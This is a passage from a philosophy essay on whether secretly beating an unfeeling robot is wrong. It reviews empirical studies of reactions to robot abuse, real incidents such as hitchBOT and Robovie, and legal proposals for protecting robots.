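However, people often represent things they hate. An actor who pretends to beat a slave in a film about slavery represents a racist beating, yet the film may be a protest against slavery. Sparrow has some sympathy for those who want to protect fantasy from moral criticism, but he notes that we typically condemn racist representations. A defender of the expressive account must distinguish representing an act from approving of it. A film's story usually makes the difference clear. The butlers' owner offers no story, and his politeness to the white robot makes an innocent reading harder to believe.

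### If nobody finds out

In Sparrow's other example, your former partner builds a realistic robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow thinks there would be something wrong with this even if you never found out.

It does seem to wrong you. A man who hides a camera in a woman's bedroom wrongs her even if she never discovers it, and making a sexual likeness of someone behind her back is a similar intrusion. You would also have much less to complain about if you had willingly helped design the robot for this purpose, and your permission could hardly make such a difference unless the wrong was done to you. So claim 4 is false in this example, because the act wrongs somebody other than the agent.

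It is less clear whom the butlers' owner wrongs if he beats the black robot in secret. The robot isn't a likeness of anyone in particular, and no individual could have given him permission on behalf of all black people. If we say that he slightly wrongs every black person, we must also say that a man who mutters a racist insult in an empty garage wrongs hundreds of millions of people. We could instead say that the secret beating wrongs nobody but is wrong because of its meaning. We would then have to reject claim 2, that an act is wrong only if it wrongs or harms someone other than the agent.

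A secret act can have a meaning without insulting anyone. If I call a colleague a fool in my diary and nobody reads it, I doubt that I have insulted him. Sparrow concedes that if enjoying representations of abuse doesn't affect how people behave, the claim that enjoying them is wrong must rest on virtue ethics. In the case of the butlers' owner, the objection would then be to his racism, which we could condemn without appealing to what his acts express.

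The account has more force against companies that make robots for people to abuse. Sparrow points out that designing such a robot takes funding, a team of engineers and a long time, so it expresses a repugnant attitude much more strongly than one customer's use of it does. He thinks this would be true even if no customer ever abused the robot.

### A robot that represents only a dog

According to *Robotics has a race problem*, people quickly identify a robot dog as a dog. By the community's standards, then, the man in the private case is acting out the beating of a dog. A man who hits his printer with a bat isn't acting out anything similar. Sparrow uses the same contrast when he suggests that designers of sex robots could avoid many of the ethical problems by making the robots look like machines.

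But it is hard to say whom the owner insults. Dogs don't understand insults, but that may not rule out insulting them. Nurses who posed a comatose patient for comic photographs would degrade him even if he never woke up. The nurses, however, would be mocking a particular man, who has dignity and a reputation. The robot doesn't represent any particular dog, and dogs in general have no reputation that a secret beating could damage.

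Sparrow's comparison with complicity doesn't depend on an insult, because a man can endorse cruelty to dogs without insulting them. But it does require the robot's owner to endorse that cruelty, and he may not. He might give money to an animal shelter and be willing to report anyone he saw beating a real dog. Even if the community determines what his act represents, that doesn't make him approve of something he abhors. If he does approve of beating real dogs, that is a fault in him whether or not he owns a robot.

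He would be easier to criticise if he had ordered an exact copy of his neighbour's spaniel because he hated the neighbour. The robot would then represent more than a dog, and she could reasonably see the beating as hostility towards her.

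## How much should the feeling that it is wrong count?

A man who secretly beats his own unfeeling robot dog may insult nobody, breach no duty to anyone else and make nobody's life worse. Many people will accept all this and still feel that he does something wrong. That feeling may be evidence against any theory on which he does nothing wrong, or it may be a mistake, in which case someone should be able to explain why so many people make it. To decide which it is, it helps to know what people feel when somebody mistreats a robot and what causes the feeling.

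### What people do and say when someone hurts a robot

Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot in place of the actor. Twenty students and employees of a Dutch university taught the robot pairs of words and gave it an electric shock for each mistake, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time. The robot shook its arms, begged them to stop and complained that the shocks hurt. All twenty continued to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version of Milgram's experiment that the study copied. In a second experiment, the researchers told 25 students to "kill" a small crawling robot with a hammer. One student protested that the robot was innocent, and another called the task inhumane.

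The first group showed compassion for the robot, but they all continued when the experimenter urged them to. Their obedience is weak evidence of what they thought was right, since many of Milgram's volunteers also continued while believing they were hurting a man.

Two studies from 2013 measured compassion for robots using the robot dinosaur Pleo. Bushwick reports in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* that forty volunteers became physically agitated when they watched someone torture the robot, which cried and choked, and felt bad afterwards. The second study scanned the brains of 14 viewers and found more concern for an abused human than for an abused robot.

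Feeling sorry for a robot is different from judging that someone has acted wrongly. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) asked participants directly for the moral judgement. They used a spoof video in which men bully what looks like Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. The video's makers had filmed an actor and then covered him with a computer-generated robot, so the researchers could show almost exactly the same kicks, insults and gunshots with either a human or a robot victim. Each participant watched 14 clips of one version and rated what the bullies did on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"), where 2 meant "unacceptable" and 3 "frowned upon".

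The researchers analysed the answers of 127 people, after removing 39 who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic. The average rating was 2.40 for the human victim and 2.53 for the robot. If there were no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. Bartneck and Keijsers concluded that participants thought mistreating a robot was as immoral as abusing a human.

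The experiment doesn't show that the ratings were equal. A study can fail to find a difference because there isn't one or because it has too few participants to detect it. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.10 to 0.36, so the data fit a gap of zero but also one of a third of a point, or about half a standard deviation. To show that the ratings were equal for practical purposes, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand what size of gap was too small to matter, then find the whole interval within that limit. When they put the excluded participants back in, the averages were 2.41 and 2.61, and the gap came closer to statistical significance.

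Even identical ratings wouldn't have shown that people thought abusing a robot was as bad as abusing a person. The scale measures whether an act is allowed, not how bad it is, and shoplifting and murder are both forbidden. In one clip a man fires a gun at the victim, and it is hard to believe that participants thought shooting a robot was as serious as shooting a person.

Bartneck and Keijsers also didn't tell participants whether the robot could feel pain. They argue that people who thought it couldn't should have judged the abuse less harshly, but this assumes that only suffering could make the abuse wrong. They suggest that the ratings may have been similar because participants saw the robot as humanlike, or because they thought abusive behaviour was immoral whoever the victim was.

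The researchers prefer the first explanation because of two further clips in which the victim fights back. Participants found fighting back more acceptable from the man (3.74) than from the robot (2.99). That seems to count against the explanation, because people who saw the robot as humanlike should have been more willing to accept it defending itself.

Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) came closer to the private case in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*. Their participants read about a robot called George, which either could detect and show emotions or had no emotional abilities. A man called Dr Richardson regularly either oiled George's circuits or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. Participants rated his behaviour from 1, "extremely wrong", to 7, "extremely right".

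In the first experiment, with 429 participants, the average rating was 2.33 for stabbing the robot, George, and 5.14 for oiling him. But Dr Richardson stabbed George because he envied George's creator, so participants may have thought that he was wronging the creator. In the second experiment, with 677 participants, Dr Richardson was the creator and was bored with keeping George running. The average rating for stabbing was still 2.72. Neither experiment found clear evidence that George's emotional abilities affected how wrong the stabbing seemed, although a small effect is possible.

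Most participants doubted that George could feel pain. In the second experiment, those who read that an unemotional George had been stabbed averaged 1.57 on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant they strongly disagreed that it could feel pain. This is the best evidence that many people would condemn the private case. It is not conclusive, because the researchers also stressed that Dr Richardson knew he was harming the robot, which may have suggested to participants that there was a victim.

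### Explaining the feeling away

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by showing that what causes it has little to do with whether it is true. Smart used one when he compared our disgust at a harmless sadist to a dislike of cheese that electric shocks had produced. Applied to robots, the argument runs as follows:

1. People judge that it is wrong to mistreat a robot because the robot has a humanlike or animal-like shape.
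2. If a thing feels nothing, its shape is irrelevant to whether it is wrong to mistreat it.
3. A judgement that depends on something irrelevant is no evidence that an act is wrong.
4. The judgement is therefore no evidence that the owner's act is wrong.

The first premise has a plausible explanation. Until recently, nearly everything that cowered and cried out when hit could suffer, so it was useful to respond to those signs without stopping to think. A robot dog shows the same signs but doesn't suffer.

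Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the premise in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*. They showed each of 201 people one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, in which someone mistreats a spider-like robot, a two-legged robot or a humanoid one. Viewers reported about 1.1 points more anger over the two-legged and humanoid robots than over the spider. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* gives the averages as 4.19 for the two-legged robot, 4.12 for the humanoid and 3.04 for the spider. Both papers report the same number of participants, average age and average anger, so they almost certainly describe the same people and the second does not independently confirm the first.

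The videos differed in how people treated the robots as well as in the robots' shape. In the spider video, a person pulls off the robot's legs one by one. In the other two, people laugh at the robots while kicking and pushing them. The laughter may have made viewers angrier.

A larger experiment separated the effect of a humanlike body from the effects of other features. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), 1,163 people read descriptions of AIs that varied in 11 features and judged how wrong it would be to harm them. A humanlike body had one of the largest effects. *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the features varied at random across 30,238 descriptions, so the effect can't be due to humanlike bodies usually coming with, say, greater intelligence. But it also reports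 larger effects for the capacities to express emotion and to make moral judgements, so people respond to more than shape.

Sound matters too. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes an experiment in which Wieringa let people choose between shaking a robot and doing a boring task. Most were willing to shake the robot when it was silent, but chose the boring task once it made pitiful sounds. A defender of the debunking argument can amend the first premise to include behaviour as well as shape. If anything, this strengthens the argument, since nobody thinks that adding a loudspeaker makes a robot feel pain.

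Another debunking argument starts from the theory of dyadic morality, which Wieringa and colleagues were testing. According to this theory, we understand every wrong as something one being does to another, so when an act looks wrong we automatically imagine a victim who can suffer. People who condemn the private case may therefore be forgetting that the dog feels nothing. Stabbing George made participants slightly more inclined to believe it could feel pain. For the unemotional George in the second experiment, the average rose from 1.34 to 1.57.

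That change is small compared with the gap of more than two points between how wrong people thought stabbing and oiling were. Taken at face value, the averages suggest that most of the condemnation doesn't come from imagining that the robot suffers, though the few people who suspected pain could also have been the harshest judges.

The feeling may also be left over from childhood. In three studies of 415 children, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom found that children generally thought robots had moral standing and a mental life, but older children were more likely to deny that robots could have experiences. Perhaps adults keep the moral reaction after giving up the belief that supported it, which would explain why they feel uneasy about an act they can't find a reason to condemn. This is speculative, and people also keep many true beliefs from childhood.

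How much these explanations weaken the evidence depends on how likely we would be to have the feeling if the act were not wrong. Suppose you are undecided, and you think you would be 90% likely to feel that the beating was wrong if it was. If you would be 80% likely to feel this even if it wasn't, because anything that cowers sets the feeling off, then having the feeling should raise your confidence that the beating is wrong only from 50% to about 53%. If you would be only 30% likely to feel it even if the beating wasn't wrong, your confidence should rise to 75%. The numbers are invented to illustrate how a debunking explanation can weaken evidence without destroying it.

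Even a successful debunking argument wouldn't show that the beating is permissible. If your watch reads noon and you learn that it has stopped, you can no longer rely on it, but it may still be noon.

The second premise is more open to dispute than the first. It is a moral claim, so no experiment on people's reactions can establish it. Nyholm describes a disagreement among ethicists about whether treating robots as if they were people or animals is a mistake or can sometimes be fitting. An object's appearance can clearly affect what someone is doing with it. A man who throws darts at a photograph of his former wife is doing more than playing darts, even though the photograph differs from a blank card only in its ink.

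### What the feeling may be responding to

Many people who condemn mistreating a robot don't seem to regard it as a victim. Yang and colleagues quote one viewer who called the kicking "a bad reflection on the people kicking it around". Another said it seemed cruel, "although it is still a machine, without feelings". Others called the abusers bullies, or said it was a moral failing to treat something this way when it couldn't fight back.

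Other experiments had similar results. Wieringa and colleagues found that people thought Dr Richardson much less kind and helpful in general when he stabbed the robot than when he oiled it. In Küster and Swiderska's *Seeing the mind of robots* (2020), people judged malevolent intentions to be morally wrong, although they thought the intentions affected a robotic victim less than a human one.

If people are judging the abuser, they may have a good reason to care what the robot looks like. A man who hits his printer is probably annoyed that it won't print, but a man who pays for a machine that whimpers, and then hits it until it stops, probably enjoys the whimpering. The robot's lifelike appearance is then evidence about him, so it is relevant to how people judge him.

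This is a good reply to the debunking argument, but the comments support it less than they seem to. People who feel sorry for a robot, and know that they have no reason to, may look for something else to object to, and the abuser's character is the obvious candidate. Yang and colleagues found comments about character mainly among people who had watched the two-legged and humanoid robots. Those who had watched the spider more often wondered how many legs it could lose and still walk. Pulling off a robot's legs one at a time looks at least as cruel as shoving it, so if people were judging only the abuser, the spider should have prompted as many comments about character.

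A defender of the reply can point out that some viewers thought the leg-pulling was a test of the robot, which is a respectable motive, whereas people who laugh while kicking a robot don't seem to be testing it. The difference between the videos could therefore come from the apparent motives, the robots' shapes or both. Yang and colleagues also don't report how many viewers criticised the abuser's character.

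Some of the comments are really predictions. One viewer thought that anyone who wanted to mistreat a robot would probably want to mistreat people too. Like the cruel habits argument, this gives no reason to object to an owner who never hurts anyone.

The comments also support a judgment of the man more than a judgment of his act. Someone who calls the kicker a bully may think that kicking robots is wrong, may think only that decent people don't enjoy it, or may not have considered the difference.

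A person's feelings and judgement can conflict. One viewer of the spider video called the treatment morally acceptable and added, "I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." We therefore can't infer from this study's anger scores how many people thought the treatment was wrong.

### Testing the private case

None of these studies presents an owner who secretly beats a robot that definitely feels nothing. The table shows how the closest ones differ from that case.

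| Study | What people judged | Could the robot feel? | Was it the abuser's own robot? | Was the act secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and Keijsers | Men kick, insult and shoot at a robot | Not stated | Not stated | No, other people take part |
| Yang and colleagues | People dismember, kick or push a robot | Not stated | Not stated | No, someone films it |
| Wieringa and colleagues, second experiment | A man stabs a robot's sensors | It had no emotional abilities in half of the versions | He created it | Not stated |
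| Wang and colleagues | A man kicks his robot assistant out into the rain | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

The last of these, from the 2026 test of Sparrow's asymmetry, is the closest of that study's 40 stories. The robot squats in the doorway to keep out of the rain, which might well make a reader think it minds getting wet.

A better experiment would describe the private case in full. Participants would read that a man bought the robot dog to beat it, that it has no feelings, that nobody will ever find out, and that he never hurts a person or an animal afterwards. The researchers would then ask participants how confident they were of each fact. Someone who still thinks there is a 10% chance that the dog suffers is judging a different case, and the researchers should analyse that person's answers separately.

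The experiment should also vary the machine and the motive independently. Half of the participants would read about a lifelike dog that cowers, and the other half about a plain box that cost just as much. Within each half, the man would either enjoy imagining that he was hurting an animal or simply like breaking things. *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017) is a useful precedent. An actor posing as a participant was aggressive towards either a robot or a computer in similar ways. Yang and colleagues couldn't match the mistreatment across machines like this because they used videos they had found online.

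If the debunking argument is right about what causes the reaction, people should condemn beating the dog more than beating the box even when the man's motive is the same. If they are judging his character instead, their reaction should depend heavily on his motive and, once they know it, only a little on the shape. Both could matter, and the experiment would then show how much each contributes.

Participants should answer separately whether the man did something wrong, whether he is a bad person and whether they feel sorry for the robot. They should also rate an act that almost everyone permits, such as smashing one's own old printer, and one that almost everyone condemns, such as beating a real dog. Without these comparisons, an average of 2.7 is hard to interpret. If the answers vary about as much as they did in Wieringa and colleagues' second experiment, the researchers would need about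 330 people in each of the four groups to estimate the difference between any two groups to within 0.2 points.

It would also be worth asking everyone again after a few minutes' thought. Wieringa and colleagues report earlier research in which people saw fewer victims in apparently harmless wrongs when they had time to respond than when they had to hurry. If people condemn the owner less after thinking, the feeling deserves less weight, but if they still condemn the owner as much, they have at least considered the facts.

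### Changing the theory or accepting its verdict

Suppose most people still believe the owner acted wrongly after understanding the case and thinking it over. A theory on which he did nothing wrong would conflict with their judgement, but we would still have to decide whether to give up the theory or the judgement.

Philosophers often approach such conflicts through a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. We start with judgements about particular cases, preferably ones we make calmly, knowing the facts and with nothing to gain. We also consider general principles that might explain those judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever we have less reason to keep, and we continue until they all fit together. In wide reflective equilibrium, we also consider what else we know, including psychologists' findings about why we make the judgements we do.

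When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a particular case, we may revise either one. Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill may give up that principle after thinking about self-defence. Someone who feels it is wrong to cut up a dead body may decide the feeling is mistaken after learning how surgeons train, even if the sight still makes him queasy.

In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, Sparrow looks for claims about virtue and vice that would let him keep his different reactions to cruelty and kindness toward robots. Someone who finds those claims hard to believe could instead give up the reaction to cruelty.

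The theories would have to change in ways that affect other cases to imply that the owner's act is wrong. A welfarist could accept Moore's view that cruel pleasure is bad in itself, but would then have to say that preventing the owner's delight is worth at least some pain to a real dog. A Kantian could hold that the owner degrades himself, but would need to explain why this complaint is better than Kant's complaints about begging and gay sex. Each of these seems a lot to accept in order to get one unusual case right.

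Someone who already doubts claim 2, that an act is wrong only if it wrongs or harms someone other than the agent, gives up less by accepting that the mistreatment is wrong. Such a person may have been persuaded by the shameful lie to a questioner who had no business asking, or by the community that uses up its resources without making anyone worse off. But rejecting claim 2 only allows that an act can be wrong without a victim. It doesn't establish that mistreating the robot is wrong, and we would still need to say what is wrong with it.

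The alternative is to accept that the owner does nothing wrong, which is less callous than it sounds. People who take this view can still think the owner is cruel if he enjoys the thought of a dog in pain, and they can refuse to have anything to do with him. They can also condemn beating a robot that might be able to feel, or one that somebody else loves. And they don't have to accept the act-utilitarian's stranger conclusion that the owner may be *obliged* to beat the robot.

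He doesn't have to get rid of the feeling either. People who step onto a glass floor at the top of a tower are often afraid even though they know it will hold, but they would be unwise to train themselves out of their fear of heights. Pity for things that cower is similarly useful, since most of them are alive. On this view, the feeling is generally a good guide, but it is a poor one when we know that a machine feels nothing.

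Accepting the verdict also has a drawback, which is easier to see if we replace the dog with a robot toddler that calls the man by name and begs him to stop. The toddler feels nothing either, so anyone who acquits the man in the first case because the robot can't feel must acquit him in the second. Many people who could accept the verdict about the dog will find this one very hard to accept.

A defender of the debunking argument would expect people to react more strongly to the beating of a more humanlike robot, whether or not beating it is any worse. The stronger reaction is therefore not much additional evidence by itself. But it may reflect what seems a reasonable suspicion, that a man who wants to beat a likeness of a toddler is worse than one who wants to beat a likeness of a dog.

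On the present evidence, the feeling gives us more reason to think badly of the owner than to think that his act is wrong. People's comments are often about his character, and we can accept those criticisms without adopting a theory of right action that counts the beating as wrong. Someone who sets aside the dog's imagined pain and any danger to others, and is still certain that the act itself is wrong, can reasonably keep that judgement while looking for a theory to explain it. But the judgement alone gives people who don't share it only a weak reason to give up a theory that works well elsewhere.

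## Judging real cases: testing, vandalism and private cruelty

The man in the private case owns the robot dog, nobody sees him, and the dog certainly feels nothing. Real incidents are often easier to judge because they don't meet all these conditions. Most robots that people attack in public belong to somebody else, so claim 4, that the act wrongs or harms nobody else, is usually false and the puzzle doesn't arise.

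### Five questions for a judge

Someone judging a real case can ask five questions, beginning with those that are easiest to answer.

1. Whose property is the robot, and did the owner agree to this treatment?
2. Who sees it happen, or is affected in some other way?
3. Why does the person do it?
4. Whom or what does the robot represent?
5. Could the robot feel it?

Someone who attacks a robot without its owner's consent wrongs the owner, whatever else is true of the case. But he would wrong her in the same way by smashing her bicycle, so anyone who thinks attacking the robot is worse needs another reason. The attack may also affect people who were fond of the robot or needed it to work, and children who might copy what they see. The attacker's motive matters too, because the same blow can be a test, a joke or an act of malice.

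What a robot represents can also count in the attacker's favour. Sparrow discusses a young woman who kicked a robot dog hard in the head. He suggests that when the authorities use robots to spy on people and police them, some hostility to robots in shared spaces may be a sign of a healthy democracy. He even allows that asking what sort of person would do such a thing might be a reason to give these robots "the boot". A protester who kicks a police robot is probably thinking of the police rather than of dogs, though she may still owe compensation for the damage.

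The question of whether the robot could feel comes last only because the answer is rarely in serious doubt with present robots. If it could feel, owning it would no longer entitle anyone to beat it for fun, and the judge would have to reconsider the earlier answers.

### Four cases

An engineer who kicks a robot to test its balance, as in the Spot video, does nothing wrong. His employer owns the robot and wants him to kick it. The test is also useful, because a heavy robot that topples when someone bumps into it could injure people. He isn't acting out cruelty to dogs, just as someone who runs crash tests isn't acting out a road accident.

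People may still find the film upsetting. Bartneck and Keijsers describe other videos in which Boston Dynamics employees used a hockey stick to take a box from the humanoid robot Atlas, which many viewers saw as abusive teasing. The company has since added a disclaimer that the behaviour "does not irritate or harm the robot". The viewers' distress was a good reason to explain the tests, but not to stop them. If the engineer kept kicking after he had his results, because he enjoyed watching the robot stagger, he could no longer defend the kicks as testing.

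HitchBOT was a robot about four feet tall that Canadian researchers sent out to hitchhike. It had travelled safely across Canada and parts of Europe, according to DW's *Hitchhiking robot wrecked in Philadelphia* (2015), but it lasted only two weeks in the United States. On 1 August 2015, somebody in Philadelphia damaged it beyond repair.

Whoever did this wronged the researchers by destroying their property and ending their experiment. The vandalism also upset people who had followed the robot's travels. The Associated Press's *Hitchhiking robot's cross-country trip in US ends in Philly* (2015) reports that hitchBOT's co-creator Frauke Zeller worried most about the children who loved it, and that her team decided not to release the last photo of it. Such distress isn't a circular reason for calling the vandalism wrong, as a stranger's disapproval of the private case may be, because a child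 who loved hitchBOT would also have been sad if a lorry had run it over by accident.

Fox Business' *Hitchhiking robot on cross-country trip in US meets its demise* reports that the robot's creators didn't know who destroyed it or why. The culprit may have enjoyed tearing apart something with a face, or may have been drunk or looking for parts to sell. We can therefore be confident that the act was wrong while knowing very little about the character of the person who did it. In the private case, we know more about the person's character but are less confident that the act was wrong.

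The local columnist Brian Hickey thought the public reaction was excessive. Hickey (2015), *Don't you dare blame Philadelphia for hitchBOT's death*, contrasts a tabloid's front-page headline about the robot, "CRUEL AND INHUMAN!", with human tragedies that really were cruel. His complaint about proportion is fair, but it doesn't excuse the vandalism.

The children who attacked a robot called Robovie are harder to judge. Dražen Brščić and colleagues operated the robot remotely in a shopping mall in Osaka. When someone blocked its path, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it went the other way. Darling reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* that children blocked the robot on purpose, particularly in groups with no adults nearby. Some kicked, punched and shook it, and one child called it an idiot eight times.

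The researchers then programmed Robovie to estimate the risk of abuse from how long an encounter had lasted, how crowded the area was and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a taller person or a busier area, which reduced the abuse.

In a related study, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 of the five- to nine-year-olds who had seriously abused the robot. Seventeen described it as human-like and only three as machine-like. About half thought they had caused the robot stress or pain. Most said they had done it out of curiosity or because they enjoyed it.

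The children's beliefs matter more than the damage, which seems to have been slight. A child who thinks Robovie is in pain and kicks it again for fun is willing to hurt something, unlike the owner in the private case. Sparrow's comparison with attempted murder therefore fits that child better than it fits the owner. A five-year-old is much less to blame than an adult would be, but a parent still has a reason to step in. Telling the child that robots can't feel would correct the mistake, but it wouldn't deal with the child's willingness to keep kicking something they thought was in pain.

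In the fourth case, on 16 September 2025, the streamer IShowSpeed met Rizzbot, a humanoid robot in a cowboy hat that was popular for its videos with people, during a livestream. Asia Business Daily's *Influencer Sued for $1 Million After Assaulting Robot Influencer* reports that the two mocked each other's appearance, that the robot made an obscene gesture and refused to apologise, and that he then punched it in the face and choked it. The company behind the robot, Social Robotics, sued him for $1 million. According to The Express Tribune's *iShowSpeed sued after company alleges he attacked and damaged its viral ‘Rizzbot’*, the complaint alleges that he also threw the robot to the ground, and that it could no longer walk properly and its cameras failed. GDN Online, which described the suit as in its very early stages, reports that the company also says it lost a planned appearance with the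 YouTube star MrBeast.

Whether he wronged the company depends largely on what it had agreed to. The company says he damaged the robot without its "implied consent". A company that sends a rude robot onto a comedian's livestream can expect some rough treatment, but it hasn't agreed to let him break the robot. If he did what the complaint alleges, he wronged the company.

His character is harder to judge from the video. Talk Radio 960 AM reports that the suit describes him as "angry and agitated", but he was also entertaining an audience, so some of the anger may have been for show. Provocation partly excuses hitting a person who meant to insult you. Rizzbot presumably didn't mean anything by its gesture, though whoever programmed or controlled it may have. So he has less of an excuse for losing his temper, but he also hit something he had no reason to think he could hurt.

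The table gives the verdict on each case by each ground of condemnation.

| Case | Duty to the owner | Harm to other people | Possible pain | Effect on habits | Character | Relationship or meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer tests a robot | Not breached | Some viewers upset | No | No sign of any | Nothing to criticise | No insult |
| Vandal destroys hitchBOT | Breached | Fans upset, including children | No | Unknown | Unknown, since the motive is | Destroys something people loved |
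| Children kick Robovie | Breached, but slightly | Other children may copy them | No, though about half thought so | Plausible at their age, but unproven | Bad sign if they thought it hurt | No clear insult |
| Streamer attacks Rizzbot | Breached, if the allegations are true | Lost business, by the company's account | No sign of any | Unknown | Temper, showmanship or both | No clear insult |

In the three cases where somebody may have acted wrongly, the owner's complaint is the most secure ground. Possible pain doesn't condemn anyone.

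### Wrong and illegal

Most lies and broken promises are legal, so deciding that an act is wrong doesn't settle whether the law should forbid it. The law already forbids most attacks on robots. Mamak (2022) points out in *Should violence against robots be banned?* that destroying somebody else's robot is a crime against property.

Property law doesn't stop people from beating their own robots, and it may not cover a kick that does no significant damage. It also protects the owner's interests rather than those of other people who cared about the robot. Refinery29's *Cute Hitchhiking Robot’s Trek Cut Short Because Americans Are Awful* (2015) reported that hitchBOT's makers didn't intend to press charges, and the children who loved it had no property claim of their own.

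Darling has proposed filling these gaps with limited protection for robotic companions, modelled on animal abuse laws. Those laws restrict what owners may do to their own animals, even at home, so a close copy would also forbid private cruelty to robotic companions. As quoted in Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), she assumes that society wants to protect animals because of our attachments to them, regardless of their capacities. If so, we might want to protect robots for the same reason. But many people support animal cruelty laws because animals suffer, and would want to protect even a stray that nobody was attached to. They can support those laws without supporting similar ones for robots that feel nothing.

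Darling also appeals to the cruel habits argument, which lacks direct evidence, and to character. Zuckerman (2013) reports in *Kate Darling on robot ethics* that when a woman asked whether being willing to torture a robot made her a bad person, Darling said yes. Tim Davies, an audience member, objected that the law is generally concerned with the consequences of people's actions, not with their character. The law does consider states of mind, as when it distinguishes murder from manslaughter, but in that case it is judging how serious a killing was.

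Danaher has a more direct argument for punishing an act that harms nobody else. It relies on legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid some acts just because they are immoral. His subject is sex robots, and his argument, which Danaher summarises in numbered steps, is roughly this:

1. The criminal law may regulate acts that are morally wrong even if they harm nobody else.
2. Using a robot to act out rape or child sexual abuse is wrong in this way.
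3. The criminal law may therefore regulate it.

Danaher (2017) relies on two other philosophers to defend the first premise. Steven Wall thinks the law can sometimes punish acts that harm the moral character of the person who does them, and Antony Duff thinks it can punish certain public wrongs that harm nobody else. In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, Danaher calls the argument tentative and says the framework might also lead people to question the case for criminalisation.

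To apply the argument to the private case, we would have to replace the second premise with the claim that beating a lifelike robot dog for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody else. But that claim is what is in dispute, so legal moralism can't settle it. Gavaghan and King make the same point in *Westworld, ethics and maltreating robots* when they ask what makes an act immoral if it has no victim and offends nobody, and whether the answer would also condemn people who enjoy shooting each other at paintball. The second premise is much easier to accept in Danaher's own examples, because those robots represent people, including children, as victims of terrible crimes.

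Even if the law may forbid an act, a ban might not be worth enforcing, because the police would have to find out what people do to their own machines at home. Controlling trade is less intrusive. *How Should we Regulate Child Sex Robots* (2020) recounts that in 2017 British prosecutors had no law that explicitly banned buying or selling child sex dolls, so they successfully used an 1876 law against importing "obscene" items. A similar approach to robots could concentrate on companies that sell them for people to abuse. Sparrow thinks these companies are easier to condemn than their customers.

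Mamak would ban violence against life-like robots in public but leave it legal in private. His model is the law against public nudity, which doesn't imply that being naked at home is wrong. His draft reads, "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." The punishment would be a reprimand or a fine, without a criminal record. He chose "life-like" because anyone can see whether a robot looks like a person or an animal, whereas Darling's category of social robots depends on what a robot is for, which a passer-by may not know.

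This proposal relies on the discomfort of people who see the violence, so nobody has to decide whether robots have moral standing. Mamak says the law can respond to that discomfort whether or not it is justified. Gavaghan and King think there may be a case for protecting people from seeing such behaviour, but not for banning it just because people dislike the thought that someone, somewhere, is doing it. David Levy, quoted by Sweeney, worries that people who mistreat humanlike robots set an example of how to treat human beings. That worry also applies only if somebody sees the mistreatment.

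Mamak's draft ban would exempt artistic violence but seems to forbid an engineer from deliberately kicking a robot in a park to test it. Some scholars also think we already have too many criminal offences. Mamak answers that rejecting his ban for this reason could mean rejecting the ban on public indecency too. But he admits that spitting and screaming, which also bother people, are mostly legal. A legislature can reasonably keep its old rules about offensive behaviour without adding a new one each time people find something unpleasant to watch. Existing property law, with a fine for anyone who persistently obstructs a working robot, would deal with most of the public cases.

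### Robots that seem to suffer

Designers might prevent some abuse by making robots seem distressed, since pitiful sounds made people in Wieringa's experiment reluctant to shake a robot. Other laboratory studies suggest that a robot's emotional reactions can prompt bystanders to intervene. In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues (2022) think social robots must be able to recognise abuse and respond to it. They argue that because robots have gendered identities, handling abuse badly could reinforce gender-based violence.

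A robot's show of distress may not stop the children who most need deterring. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, report that attempts to provoke pity don't seem to work well, so they tried anger. In their laboratory, children stood in the way of a robot that stayed calm, scolded them, showed quiet anger or showed fury, shouting things like "Get out of the way, now!" Only fury significantly reduced how often the children blocked the robot, and even fury didn't significantly reduce the total time they spent blocking it. Many children were curious or amused. One felt sorry for the robot but still wanted to hear what it would say.

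Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that the furious robot worked because it was scary, and they ask who would be responsible if it frightened a child too much. Displays of distress have a different drawback because companies can exploit them. Wieringa has warned about virtual pets that seem upset until their owners pay to feed them. Gavaghan and King think people will need to learn to tell what really deserves their concern from what only imitates it, and a robot that whimpers to protect itself makes this harder.

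Private cruelty suggests another objection, because a designer who adds a whimper may deter most people from mistreating the robot but will also be selling cruel customers what they want.

A robot can protect itself without pretending to suffer. Robovie did so by moving towards adults, although this interrupted its work. Starship's delivery robots screech when somebody picks them up. Like a car alarm, a screech can attract attention without making anyone think the machine is in pain. An alarm won't stop an owner who beats his own robot at home, but in that case there is nobody else's property to protect.
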